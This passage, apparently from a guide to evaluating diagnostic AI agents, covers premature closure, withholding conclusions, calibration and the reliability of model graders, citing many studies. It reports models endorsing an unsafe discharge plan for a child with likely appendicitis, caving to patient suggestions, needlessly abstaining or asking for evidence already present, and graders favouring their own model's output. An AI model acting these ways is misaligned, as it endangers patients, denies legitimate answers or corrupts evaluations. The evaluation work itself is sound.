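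Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026), in *DoC*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to decide when to commit to a diagnosis while following a conversation it does not take part in. On 60 transcripts of simulated emergency calls, its first diagnosis was right in 76.7% of cases, compared with 82.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 75.0% for GPT-6 Sol, both with thinking disabled. Given the complete transcript, Qwen3-1.7B and Claude Opus 5 each scored 80.0% and GPT-6 Sol scored 81.1%, so waiting until the end would have raised GPT-6 Sol's accuracy by about six points but would not have improved Claude Opus 5's.

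A clinician who read the same transcripts step by step was right in 68.3% of first commitments and 90.0% of final diagnoses. The result comes from one person, but it suggests that fairly inaccurate first diagnoses are tolerable if the diagnostician keeps listening and revises them well.

Ge and colleagues also score each decision to wait. They force the model to name a diagnosis at that point and count waiting as correct if the diagnosis is wrong. They count committing as correct if the diagnosis is right, so a lucky guess is scored as a well-timed commitment.

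### Forcing the interview to continue

A continuation test shows whether a particular agent stops too soon. The evaluator lets the agent finish, deletes its diagnosis from the conversation, and prevents it from diagnosing again until it has asked five more questions. The instruction to continue should be neutral, such as "Continue the interview", because "Are you sure?" hints at an error. The evaluator also has to continue interviews that ended in a correct diagnosis, to see whether more questions lead the agent to a wrong one.

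Suppose an evaluator does this with 100 interviews:

| | Right after five more questions | Wrong after five more questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right at the natural stop** | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| **Wrong at the natural stop** | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| **Total** | 68 | 32 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 68%. Asking more questions corrects 12 of the 40 errors but makes 4 correct diagnoses wrong. The other 28 errors either have a cause other than stopping too early or need better questions than the agent asked. Only 16 diagnoses change between right and wrong, so the 12 to 4 split could still be due to chance (p = 0.08), and the evaluator would want more interviews.

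Some of the 12 corrections might have happened without any new evidence, as in the reruns used to sort failures. Feng and colleagues measured how easily a model's response changes by either repeating an earlier piece of evidence or adding an irrelevant remark, such as one about the weather, at the same point in a case. Neither version added new evidence, but the model's next response differed between them in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, depending on the model.

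The test therefore needs a control. The evaluator makes a second copy of each conversation at its natural stop, deletes the diagnosis, and asks the agent for it again without allowing further questions. Suppose that 5 wrong diagnoses become right in the control and 3 right ones become wrong, for an accuracy of 62%. The extra questions then account for about 7 of the 12 corrections and 6 points of the 8-point gain in accuracy. A stricter control also adds five turns in which the patient repeats earlier answers, so that the two conversations are equally long.

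Feng and colleagues ran a similar test in which the missing evidence arrived automatically. They blocked every answer before the marked turn, then let the model decide as usual. Among cases that a model had originally answered early, 32.9% to 50.5% changed from failure to success. Far fewer changed from success to failure, for net gains of 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points. By contrast, when Kesmen and colleagues made GPT-5.6 find further evidence through its own questions, it added mostly wrong diagnoses.

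The two studies used different models and tasks, but both suggest that a longer interview helps mainly when it brings out the decisive findings. If an agent corrects its diagnosis when given those findings directly, but not after asking five more questions, improving its questions matters more than delaying its conclusion.

### Accuracy and coverage over turns

The choice of five extra questions is arbitrary. Plotting coverage and the accuracy of the working diagnosis against the number of questions asked shows how many extra questions would have been worthwhile. Every interview has to continue to the same limit, with a mark where the agent chose to stop. Otherwise, the right side of the plot will contain only the cases that took longest, which are probably the hardest, and accuracy may appear to fall.

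Here are the points for two invented agents. To keep the example simple, agent S always stops after 8 questions and agent T after 18.

| Questions asked | S: coverage | S: accuracy | T: coverage | T: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 12% | 10% | 12% |
| 4 | 32% | 41% | 45% | 55% |
| 8 | 48% | **60% (stop)** | 62% | 67% |
| 13 | 65% | 68% | 64% | 68% |
| 18 | 67% | 68% | 65% | **67% (stop)** |

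S stops too early. Both of its curves are still rising at 8 questions and level off around 13. T stops late, since its last ten questions add almost nothing to either curve.

If coverage keeps rising while accuracy stays flat, the agent is collecting evidence that it can't use or doesn't need, and stopping later won't help. If accuracy rises while coverage stays flat, the list of relevant findings may be incomplete, or the model may simply be changing its answer. The control without new evidence can help distinguish these two explanations.

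The plot should show the current working diagnosis rather than the first answer. In MINT, the accuracy of GPT-5-mini's first answers leveled off after a few turns, while its current answers kept improving as the model revised them. A plot of first answers would have made the later evidence look useless.

Averages can also hide a mixture of early and late stops. For each interview, the evaluator can find the question after which the working diagnosis stays right and compare it with the natural stop. If the agent stopped before that question, it stopped too soon. If it continued well past it, it may have wasted questions, unless it used them to rule out a dangerous alternative. Ge and colleagues use a similar rule to estimate when a diagnosis becomes possible: from that point on, at least 75% of eight sampled diagnoses must be right. Interviews in which the working diagnosis never becomes right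 need a separate count, because the plot can't show whether a better question would have led to the right diagnosis.

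## Testing whether the agent withholds a conclusion it cannot justify

Some interviews can't end in a justified diagnosis, however well the agent asks. For example, a 72-year-old who has had a headache for three weeks and has eaten only soup since losing a tooth can't say whether chewing hurts. Telling giant cell arteritis from a tension headache would then take an examination or a scan of the arteries, which an agent can't do by chat. The agent should say that it can't tell which condition the patient has, explain how to find out, and refer the patient urgently.

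An evaluator should score referral separately from the decision to withhold a diagnosis. An agent that replies only "I can't tell" has rightly withheld a diagnosis, but a patient with a sight-threatening condition may still go blind without a referral.

### Building a case that no question can settle

The simplest method is to delete the decisive finding from the case file, but this works only with some simulated patients. The one Mohamed and colleagues use says "No" when the agent asks about a symptom missing from the record, so deleting jaw pain, for example, produces a false denial. Deletion works with the patient built by Long and colleagues, which expresses uncertainty when a question matches nothing in the file. Marking the finding as "not known" is safer with any simulator.

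Deleting information also often leaves enough evidence for an answer. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) cut the second half of the user's last message from conversations in HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Of 33 altered prompts audited, 14 were still answerable and 7 asked for rewriting or administrative help rather than a clinical decision. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), annotators thought a clinician would withhold an answer to only 38 of 49 altered questions. Clinicians should therefore read each altered file and list the diagnoses that remain open. At least two should do this independently, because experts don't always agree on when to withhold a conclusion.

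A second method keeps the finding in the file but makes the patient unable to report it, however the agent words the question. The patient might be confused, or a parent might be answering for a baby. Vague answers aren't enough, because a direct question might still elicit the finding. Some patients in *Think Like a Doctor*, for example, hide missing details behind long, irrelevant talk.

The evidence needed to justify a conclusion may still be available from the program that supplies examination and test results. An agent that can query this program should order the test, and one that can't should refer the patient, so the answer key has to account for which tools the agent has.

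The third method removes the correct option from an exam question. It needs no simulated patient and works on any set of multiple-choice questions.

### An answerable twin for every case

An agent that always refuses would get a perfect score on unanswerable cases. Each unanswerable case therefore needs an answerable version that describes the same patient with enough evidence for a conclusion. But if the answerable versions are always complete, an agent can pass by refusing whenever any information is missing, even information the conclusion doesn't need.

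*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by leaving gaps in both versions. It uses 16 clinical scores, such as CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. A previous stroke counts for two points. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more count for one each, and a total of two or more means high risk. If the record doesn't mention diabetes, a patient with a previous stroke is at high risk either way. But if the patient's only known risk factor is high blood pressure, the total could be one or two, so it's impossible to tell whether the risk is high. A case is answerable if the lowest and highest possible totals fall on the same side of the threshold.

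Eight models chose among "met", "not met" and "unable to determine", and each was tested only on scores it had already explained correctly. The cautious prompt included instructions to reason step by step and to choose "unable to determine" when uncertain. The table shows the share of correct responses.

| Model | Incomplete but answerable: plain prompt | Incomplete but answerable: cautious prompt | Unanswerable: plain prompt | Unanswerable: cautious prompt |
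|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 85% | 11% | 57% |
| o3-pro | 97% | 97% | 34% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 86% | 57% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 43% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 93% | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 62% | 64% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% | 89% | 32% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 72% | 62% | 69% |

With complete information, every model scored at least 93%. On incomplete cases, the most common error was to assume a plausible value for the missing item. This accounted for 102 of the 125 errors that the models made when they reasoned step by step without the instruction to be cautious. GPT-5.2 already reached 57% without that instruction, so adding it didn't help.

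Watanabe and colleagues conclude that reducing premature judgments inevitably increases needless abstention. Their results don't support "inevitably", since six of the eight models improved on unanswerable cases without getting worse on answerable ones. Each percentage is based on at most about 30 cases, so small differences are weak evidence.

Few diagnoses have a threshold as clear as a clinical score's, but evaluators can still fill in each possible answer, as they would for a score, and check whether the conclusion changes. By the earlier calculation for patients whom doctors already suspected of having arteritis, the probability of arteritis is about 68% with jaw pain and about 23% without it. Both probabilities justify imaging, so imaging is the right next step for the patient living on soup, even though that patient can't supply the evidence for a diagnosis.

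### Exam questions without a correct option

Handler and colleagues tested whether five models would abstain when a multiple-choice question had no correct option. They used 500 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. They removed the correct option from half the questions in each set, mixed these with the unaltered questions, and told the models to abstain if no option was appropriate. The models still chose an option for 55% to 81% of the altered MedQA questions and 53% to 82% of the altered AfriMed-QA questions.

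They then reran each test with a safety prompt. For the exam questions, they told the models to abstain unless highly confident that one option was clearly correct. For open-ended questions, they told the models to recommend immediate care in possible emergencies and to express uncertainty when information was missing. The table gives failure rates without and with this prompt.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 |
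|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 81% → 65% | 78% → 53% | 55% → 48% | 64% → 42% | 75% → 29% |
| AfriMed-QA | 82% → 66% | 74% → 48% | 53% → 45% | 68% → 47% | 73% → 34% |
| HealthBench | 25% → 19% | 45% → 38% | 34% → 28% | 21% → 16% | 24% → 16% |
| Adversarial queries | 59% → 51% | 91% → 82% | 77% → 62% | 74% → 54% | 90% → 76% |

The safety prompt reduced accuracy on the unaltered questions by an average of only 1.0 percentage point for four of the models. Grok 3 improved the most on the altered questions but lost more accuracy than the others on the unaltered ones. The altered and unaltered halves contained different questions, so the results can show how much caution reduces accuracy on average, but not whether a model responds differently to two versions of the same case.

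These failure rates don't measure how often an agent reaches a hasty conclusion in an interview. An exam question usually contains all the evidence needed for a diagnosis, so a model may recognize the disease but pick the closest option because the correct one isn't listed. In an interview, the evidence is missing and there are no options to choose from.

Habits from exams seem to play a large part in models' failure to abstain. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) added an "I abstain" option and found that models rarely chose it even when the question was hidden. Because the models had no evidence in that case, misjudging the evidence can't explain why they still picked a disease.

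The wording of the option to abstain and the number of wrong options also affect how often a model abstains. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removed the correct answer from difficult cases published in a medical journal and varied the wording of the option to abstain. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" in about 51% of cases, "I don't know" in 25% and "I need assistance" in 20%. On MedQA, it chose "None of the Above" 92% of the time when there was one wrong option and 65% of the time when there were four.

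Afrasyab reports much lower failure rates for newer models. When the list included "None of the other answers is correct" and the prompt mentioned such an option, Claude Opus 4.8 picked a wrong answer in 18% of 100 altered MedQA questions, GPT-5.5 in 12%, Grok 4.3 in 11% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 6%. The lower rates may reflect the newer models, an abstention option that was easier to choose, or the models' long reasoning before answering, and nobody has separated these effects. This kind of test is best used to compare prompts or models within one fixed format.

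### Open-ended questions

The 861 HealthBench questions are closer to real use because the models write their own replies. On average across the five models, 30% of replies were inappropriate. But 250 of the questions gave enough context for a direct answer to be correct, and excluding them raises the average to about 42%.

The failures were concentrated among questions that lacked context and showed no sign of danger. On these 181 questions, failure rates ranged from 73% for GPT-5.4 to 96% for DeepSeek R1, compared with 5% to 36% on 180 questions that lacked context but might have been urgent. Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to signs of danger but overlook missing information when a complaint seems harmless.

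The contrast is partly due to the scoring. A reply to a low-risk question failed if it answered directly without seeking clarification, while a reply to an urgent question failed if it gave advice without appropriate escalation. A model that sends every worrying case to the emergency room would pass the urgent questions even if it never detected that information was missing. To compare the two groups fairly, a grader would have to record whether each reply sought clarification and whether it escalated appropriately.

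The low-risk standard is also strict. One user described recurrent hand tremors with little context. Grok 3 first gave a detailed list of possible causes and interim advice. With the safety prompt, it mentioned causes briefly, recommended an evaluation and explained when to seek emergency care. The second reply scored 0.75 on the physicians' criteria, up from 0.08 for the first, although neither reply, as described, asks a clarifying question.

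The 191 adversarial queries, on which models failed 78% of the time on average, test a different behavior. In one, a five-year-old has had pain in the lower right abdomen for three days, with a fever and several classic signs of appendicitis. The user asks for notes discharging the child with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 went along with it but flagged the risk, and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. The evidence was sufficient and pointed to a surgical emergency, so the failure was in following an unsafe instruction.

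The safety prompt lowered failure rates by 4 to 8 points on HealthBench and by 9 to 20 on the adversarial queries. When the context was sufficient, the models asked for clarification or escalated in an average of 3.5% of cases with either prompt, so the safety prompt didn't make them needlessly cautious.

All these tests score a single reply, so they miss what the agent does next. An agent that offers a few possible causes of a tremor might next ask about medication and caffeine, and one that asks a good question might ignore the answer. To evaluate an interview, the evaluator should let the conversation run until the agent commits to a conclusion, refers the patient or reaches the turn limit, and then score the outcome.

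### Keeping or changing a position

Patients often suggest their own diagnosis. Guo and colleagues tested how models respond to suggestions in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026). Seventeen models first chose between two options, then received the remaining options one at a time and could keep their choice or switch.

The study measured three behaviors. In the first test, the model had to choose the correct answer and keep it while wrong ones arrived. In the second, the correct answer was absent, and the model had to choose "None of the Above" and keep that. In the third, a model that had abstained received either the correct answer or another wrong one. These are the results on MedQA for five of the models:

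| Model | Kept the correct answer | Kept a justified abstention | Accepted a correct suggestion | Accepted a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.8% | 69.5% | 93.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 41.0% | 92.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 70.8% | 33.8% | 85.0% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 56.3% | 32.7% | 91.8% | 38.5% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 5.9% | 6.1% | 47.7% | 49.2% |
| Average of all 17 | 41.0% | 25.0% | 65.7% | 36.3% |

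Accuracy averaged 57.4% when the models saw all the options at once, and presenting the options one by one lowered it by 16.4 points. Three Qwen-3 models account for more than half of that drop. They kept the correct answer 5.9% to 6.0% of the time, close to the 6.25% expected from tossing a coin on each of four turns, which looks more like a technical fault than persuasion. The other 14 models dropped by an average of 7.5 points.

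Guo and colleagues also report that abstention fell by an average of 32.4 points, but their baseline figures are the same as the models' accuracy scores. *CLEAR* reports that when the same models saw all the MedQA options at once, they abstained 30.0% of the time on average, and GPT-5.2 abstained 65.0% of the time. Measured against those rates, average abstention fell by only 5 points, and GPT-5.2's rose by 4.5 points. This comparison is rough because the prompts differed, but it suggests that most of these models were poor at abstaining even before anyone pressed them.

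GPT-5.2 was also good at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones on MedQA. It was less selective on the journal cases, where it accepted 92.9% of correct suggestions and 20.1% of wrong ones.

An evaluator can adapt this test to interviews. After the agent withholds a diagnosis, the patient in one copy of the conversation says, "My sister thinks it's migraine." In a second copy, the patient suggests the true disease. If the case is unanswerable, the agent shouldn't accept either suggestion, because naming a disease adds no evidence. In a third copy, the patient supplies the missing finding, and the agent should change its position.

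### Calibration of stated confidence

Some agents state how confident they are, and *MEDIQ* used such statements to decide when to stop asking questions. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right, so 80% of the diagnoses it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

Suppose an agent gives a diagnosis and a confidence in 100 interviews:

| Stated confidence | Interviews | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
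|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |

The usual summary, expected calibration error, averages the gaps, weighted by the number of interviews: 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 13 points. Based on the first row, a clinic that let the agent name a disease only at 90% confidence would expect 5 errors in 50 interviews and get 15.

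Good calibration isn't enough for deciding when to withhold a conclusion. An agent that reported 63% confidence in every diagnosis would be perfectly calibrated here, because 63 of the 100 diagnoses are correct, but its confidence would be the same for the 37 wrong ones.

A single calibration figure can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the agent reports 70% confidence after both three and ten questions, but is right 50% of the time after three and 90% of the time after ten. If the two groups are equally large, the combined gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) therefore measures calibration separately at each turn. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) found that the reliability of models' uncertainty estimates also varies by clinical specialty and question type, so evaluators should report results for each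 if they have enough cases.

A simpler check uses twin cases, which differ only in whether the patient can answer the key questions. If an agent is 85% confident of giant cell arteritis when the patient reports jaw pain, scalp tenderness and visual changes, and still 85% confident when the patient can't answer questions about any of these symptoms, its confidence doesn't depend on the answers.

### Wrong conclusions against needless withholding

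Here are three invented agents on 100 pairs of twin cases:

| | Agent K | Agent L | Agent M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: correct | 85 | 0 | 75 |
| Answerable: wrong | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Answerable: needlessly withheld | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Unanswerable: unjustified conclusion | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Unanswerable: rightly withheld | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Both twins handled correctly | 0 | 0 | 55 |

K always answers, so it never withholds a justified conclusion, but it gives a conclusion in every case where it should withhold one. L always withholds and makes the opposite error. Neither handles both cases in any pair correctly.

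For the answerable cases, *ROUNDS* (2026) gives three measures that should be read together: accuracy over all cases (*c*/*n*), the abstention rate (*b*/*n*) and accuracy among answered cases (*c*/(*n* − *b*)), where *n* is the number of cases, *b* the number of abstentions and *c* the number of correct diagnoses. M scores 75%, 20% and 94% on these measures, and K scores 85%, 0% and 85%. Reporting only accuracy among answered cases would favor an agent that answered just the easiest ones.

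Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, show that caution can prevent many correct diagnoses while avoiding few wrong ones. They tested Qwen 3.8 27B on 50 computer-generated patients, revealing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of each patient's evidence. In one version, the model could diagnose or abstain. In the other, it could diagnose, ask for one more item of evidence or defer to a clinician. The second version turned 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses into correct ones or deferrals, but the model made new errors in other cases, so the total fell only to 30. Correct diagnoses fell from 105 to 78.

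Having separate options for asking and deferring also revealed a fault that a single "abstain" option would hide. When Qwen had all the evidence, it still asked for more in half of the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The study has no answer key for when a model should have asked or deferred, so it can't show which of the three had the best judgment.

The number of needless referrals worth accepting to avoid one wrong conclusion depends on the disease. For giant cell arteritis, a missed case does far more harm than an unnecessary scan. Evaluators should publish the rates of both needless referrals and wrong conclusions, and test each agent at several levels of caution by varying the prompt or the confidence it needs before it may answer. If one agent makes fewer errors of both kinds than another, it is better regardless of how much harm each kind does.

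When one agent makes fewer errors on answerable cases and another makes fewer on unanswerable ones, the better choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With the cautious prompt in *ClinDet-Bench*, Gemini 3 Pro made no errors on the answerable cases but judged prematurely on 33% of the unanswerable ones. Llama 4 Maverick made errors on 38% of the answerable cases and judged prematurely on 14% of the unanswerable ones. Assuming that all of Llama's errors on answerable cases were needless abstentions and that both kinds of case were equally common, Llama would be the better choice only if a premature judgment did more than twice as much harm as a needless abstention.

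## Checking the graders and the statistics

Every error rate in an evaluation depends on individual judgments, such as whether two diagnoses match, whether a question asked about a finding, and whether the agent committed to a diagnosis too early. Clinicians can make all these judgments, but they are slow and expensive and don't always agree. Language models can grade thousands of transcripts overnight, but their mistakes may favor some agents over others. Programs that translate text into medical codes always give the same output for the same text, so they also repeat their mistakes.

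### Mapping text to medical codes

*MTDiag* relies on UMLS codes to detect which findings an agent asked about, but MedGemma was unsuitable for assigning these codes because it made some up. Chouayfati and colleagues point out that a language model learns patterns in text, not the contents of a specific database release. Searching the UMLS through its online interface also failed, because exact searches missed too many findings and looser ones favored terms that only looked similar.

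The conventional programs that replaced MedGemma, medspaCy and QuickUMLS, can't return a nonexistent code, but they can return the wrong one or none. If an agent asks "Does it hurt to comb your hair?", they may not match the question to scalp tenderness, and the agent loses credit for wording that patients understand. Evaluators should therefore check a sample of every agent's questions by hand. They should also report the UMLS release (*MTDiag* used 2025AB), because another release may produce different codes.

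Exact code matching is too strict for diagnoses because it rejects "heart attack" if the answer key specifies a heart attack in a particular artery. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) avoids this by having physicians compare the wording of the diagnoses and ignore any submitted codes. One physician judged each output and passed uncertain cases to a senior colleague, but this design doesn't show how often a second reviewer would have disagreed with the first.

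### A premature-closure flag on 100 transcripts

Suppose a model grader and a clinician independently mark the same 100 transcripts for premature closure:

| | Clinician flags | Clinician clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader flags** | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| **Grader clears** | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The grader and the clinician agree on 85 transcripts, but a grader that never flagged anything would agree with the clinician on 80.

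Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement by chance. For example, two graders might agree on 85% of transcripts, with one flagging 25% and the other 20%. If they flagged transcripts independently at these rates, both would flag 5% (0.25 × 0.20) and both would clear 60% (0.75 × 0.80), so they would agree on 65%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, or (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

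If we treat the clinician's judgments as correct, the grader's sensitivity is 75%, because it flagged 15 of the 20 premature commitments. Its precision is 60%, because 15 of its 25 flags were right. Its specificity, the share of sound interviews it did not flag, is 87.5%.

An evaluator who publishes the grader's count reports a premature-closure rate of 25%, when the rate by the clinician's count is 20%. The error would be larger for an agent that never stopped too early, which would get a rate of 12.5%, and for one that stopped too early in 60% of its interviews, which would get 50%. The grader's mistakes would shrink the difference between these two agents from 60 points to 37.5.

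Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction:

True rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.25 + 0.875 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.875 − 1) = 0.20, the clinician's rate. If the grader then marks 1,000 new transcripts and again flags 25%, this rate, taken at face value, has a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 28%. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend also allows for uncertainty about the grader's error rates, and it puts the true rate between about 8% and 33%. Having the grader mark more transcripts would hardly narrow this interval. The evaluator needs more transcripts labeled by clinicians, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the grader's error rates, especially its specificity, from only 100 transcripts.

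The correction also assumes that the grader makes the same errors with every agent. Suppose agents D and E both stop too early in 20% of interviews. The grader wrongly flags 12.5% of D's sound interviews but 25% of E's, perhaps because E writes tersely. The reported rates are 25% and 35%. Correcting both with D's error rates gives 20% and 36%, which widens the gap from 10 points to 16 even though the true rates are equal.

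In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found this problem in real data when the grader Mistral Large marked two models' answers to biology exam questions. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. Fiedler shows that applying one model's correction to both can lead evaluators to conclude with high confidence that the worse model is better. Clinicians should therefore label a sample of transcripts from each agent.

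### How well graders agree with clinicians

Model graders do best on narrow questions. In *When Patients Cut In* (2026), a grader deciding whether the agent had asked a particular question matched the human annotators on 59 of 60 trials (kappa 0.94). Deciding whether two diagnoses match is also fairly easy for them. In *DynamicDx* (2026), the grader agreed with a human reviewer on 91.5% of 71 diagnoses by GPT-5.6 Luna. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), the grader matched the physicians' consensus on all 100 sampled diagnoses and on 96% of judgments about whether an agent had met a criterion.

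Finer scales produce more disagreement, even between physicians. In *MedEvoEval* (2026), two physicians reviewed 80 simulated episodes. They agreed on 91% of diagnoses when they used two categories, but gave the same grade on a five-point scale only 71% of the time. With two categories, the automatic scorer's kappa was 0.73 with one physician and 0.80 with the other.

Explaining a failure is harder than detecting one. *MedDialBench* (2026) compared GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max as graders on 15 dialogues that people had labeled. All three correctly judged whether each diagnosis was right, but they differed sharply on whether false or withheld information from the patient had caused the error. The grading prompt went through seven versions. An evaluator who revises a prompt that often should test the final version on new transcripts, because the prompt may fit the old ones too closely.

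Judging how well an agent used its evidence is difficult for both physicians and automated graders. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared an automated grader with the majority of three physicians and found an overall kappa of 0.86, but only 0.70 for applying evidence. Individual physicians' kappas for applying evidence, measured against their two colleagues, ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. The grader's agreement was higher, but the comparison slightly favors it because a majority of three is a more stable standard than two colleagues.

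Graders had the most difficulty with omissions, which matter most for coverage. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenBioLLM-70B judge whether single replies to patients were complete. The probability that a grader would score a complete reply above an incomplete one ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50. To catch 90% of the incomplete replies, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all replies.

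When grader and clinician agreed that a reply was incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. An agreement rate on completeness can't reveal this problem, and neither can asking experts to approve a grader's assessment, as *AIPatient Arena* did. The study that reported the 24.6% figure is limited because GPT-5 Mini compared the reasons, and for one of the two datasets GPT-4.1 produced the reference labels from physicians' criteria. It also tested graders that are no longer current, and they judged single replies rather than interviews. Even so, having a grader check an interview against each item on a clinician's list of findings is safer than asking it what the interview missed.

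Results for one grader or criterion may not carry over to another. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested LLM graders on replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Agreement with the human consensus (kappa) was 0.75 for a Gemini model, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. For individual criteria, it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

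Kappa can also be high even when the grader never uses one of the categories. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) had three models vote on whether agents gave in to patients' demands in 95 simulated emergency visits. The panel's kappa with each of two clinicians was at least 0.94. But one clinician labeled 5 conversations as avoiding the issue and the other labeled 10, while the panel labeled none. A grader with that fault couldn't measure how often an agent evades a question instead of properly withholding a diagnosis.

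*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used model graders. Median agreement with experts was 83% across the 13 studies compared on that measure, and kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 across 10 studies. The choice of reference can change the result substantially. In one study, the grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

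### When kappa is low

When one category is rare, kappa can be very low even if raters nearly always agree. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people gave identical scores on one item 97% of the time, yet kappa was −0.01 because almost every conversation got the top score. Some studies also report Gwet's AC1, a statistic that is less sensitive to rare categories.

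Rare positives do not always explain a low kappa. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reports that a model grader agreed with each of two physicians on about 82% of answers, with kappas of 0.36 and 0.26. The paper attributes the low kappas to rare positives rather than disagreement, but the two physicians judged the same sample and reached a kappa of 0.78 with each other. The published figures imply that chance agreement was about 71% between the physicians and 71% to 76% between physician and grader, so most of the difference in kappa comes from real disagreement. Evaluators should publish all four counts from the agreement table so that readers can check such explanations.

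### Graders that favor their own model

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models interview the same 200 simulated patients. The models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model then ranked all eight conversations with each patient without knowing which model had conducted which. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank a model gave its own conversation with the average rank the other seven gave it.

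On average, models ranked their own conversations 0.53 to 0.62 positions higher, depending on how many turns they saw. For single answers to physicians' questions, the difference was 1.22 positions, and all eight models favored their own answers. The graders couldn't see the models' names, so hiding names doesn't eliminate this bias. Revealing the names reduced it slightly.

A self-preference of half a position out of eight is modest, but it could decide a close comparison. The seven other graders included another model from the same developer. If models from the same developer also favor each other, the true bias is larger than measured. The study measured rankings, so it can't show how often self-preference would change a yes-or-no verdict.

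The grader in *Hx2Dx Arena* was also one of the agents under test, and Handler and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as both graders and test subjects. Their main results on open-ended questions rely on GPT-5.4's grading, and GPT-5.4 had the lowest premature-closure rate on HealthBench. That ranking may well be correct, but a grader from another developer would make it more convincing. Agreement between the two graders (kappa = 0.685) doesn't show that either was right, because two models can make the same mistakes.

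### Graders that favor length

Ansari and colleagues found no clear change in self-preference as the visible conversation grew from two turns to eight. All the conversations in each ranking had the same number of turns, so the finding doesn't show whether graders prefer longer interviews.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests for length bias by padding answers without adding facts. Three of its graders, including a Llama model, tended to pick the padded version. They also picked a complete answer over a shortened one 88% to 100% of the time, so they responded to content as well as length. An evaluator can adapt this test by adding small talk and repeated answers to some transcripts and checking that the coverage and premature-closure verdicts stay the same.

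A fixed penalty for length is a cruder remedy. HealthBench Professional, a harder set of physician-written cases, deducts about three percentage points for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system, reports that its developers responded by adding a length target to the prompt, which cut the average answer from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. Any resulting gain in score may have little to do with better diagnosis. In interviews, a length penalty would also make it hard, once again, to separate thoroughness from speed.

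### Comparing agents on the same cases

Even with a perfect grader, one agent may score higher than another because it got easier cases. Giving both agents the same cases removes that advantage and makes real differences easier to detect.

Suppose agents F and G each interview the same 150 patients:

| | G right | G wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **F right** | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| **F wrong** | 14 | 36 | 50 |
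| **Total** | 84 | 66 | 150 |

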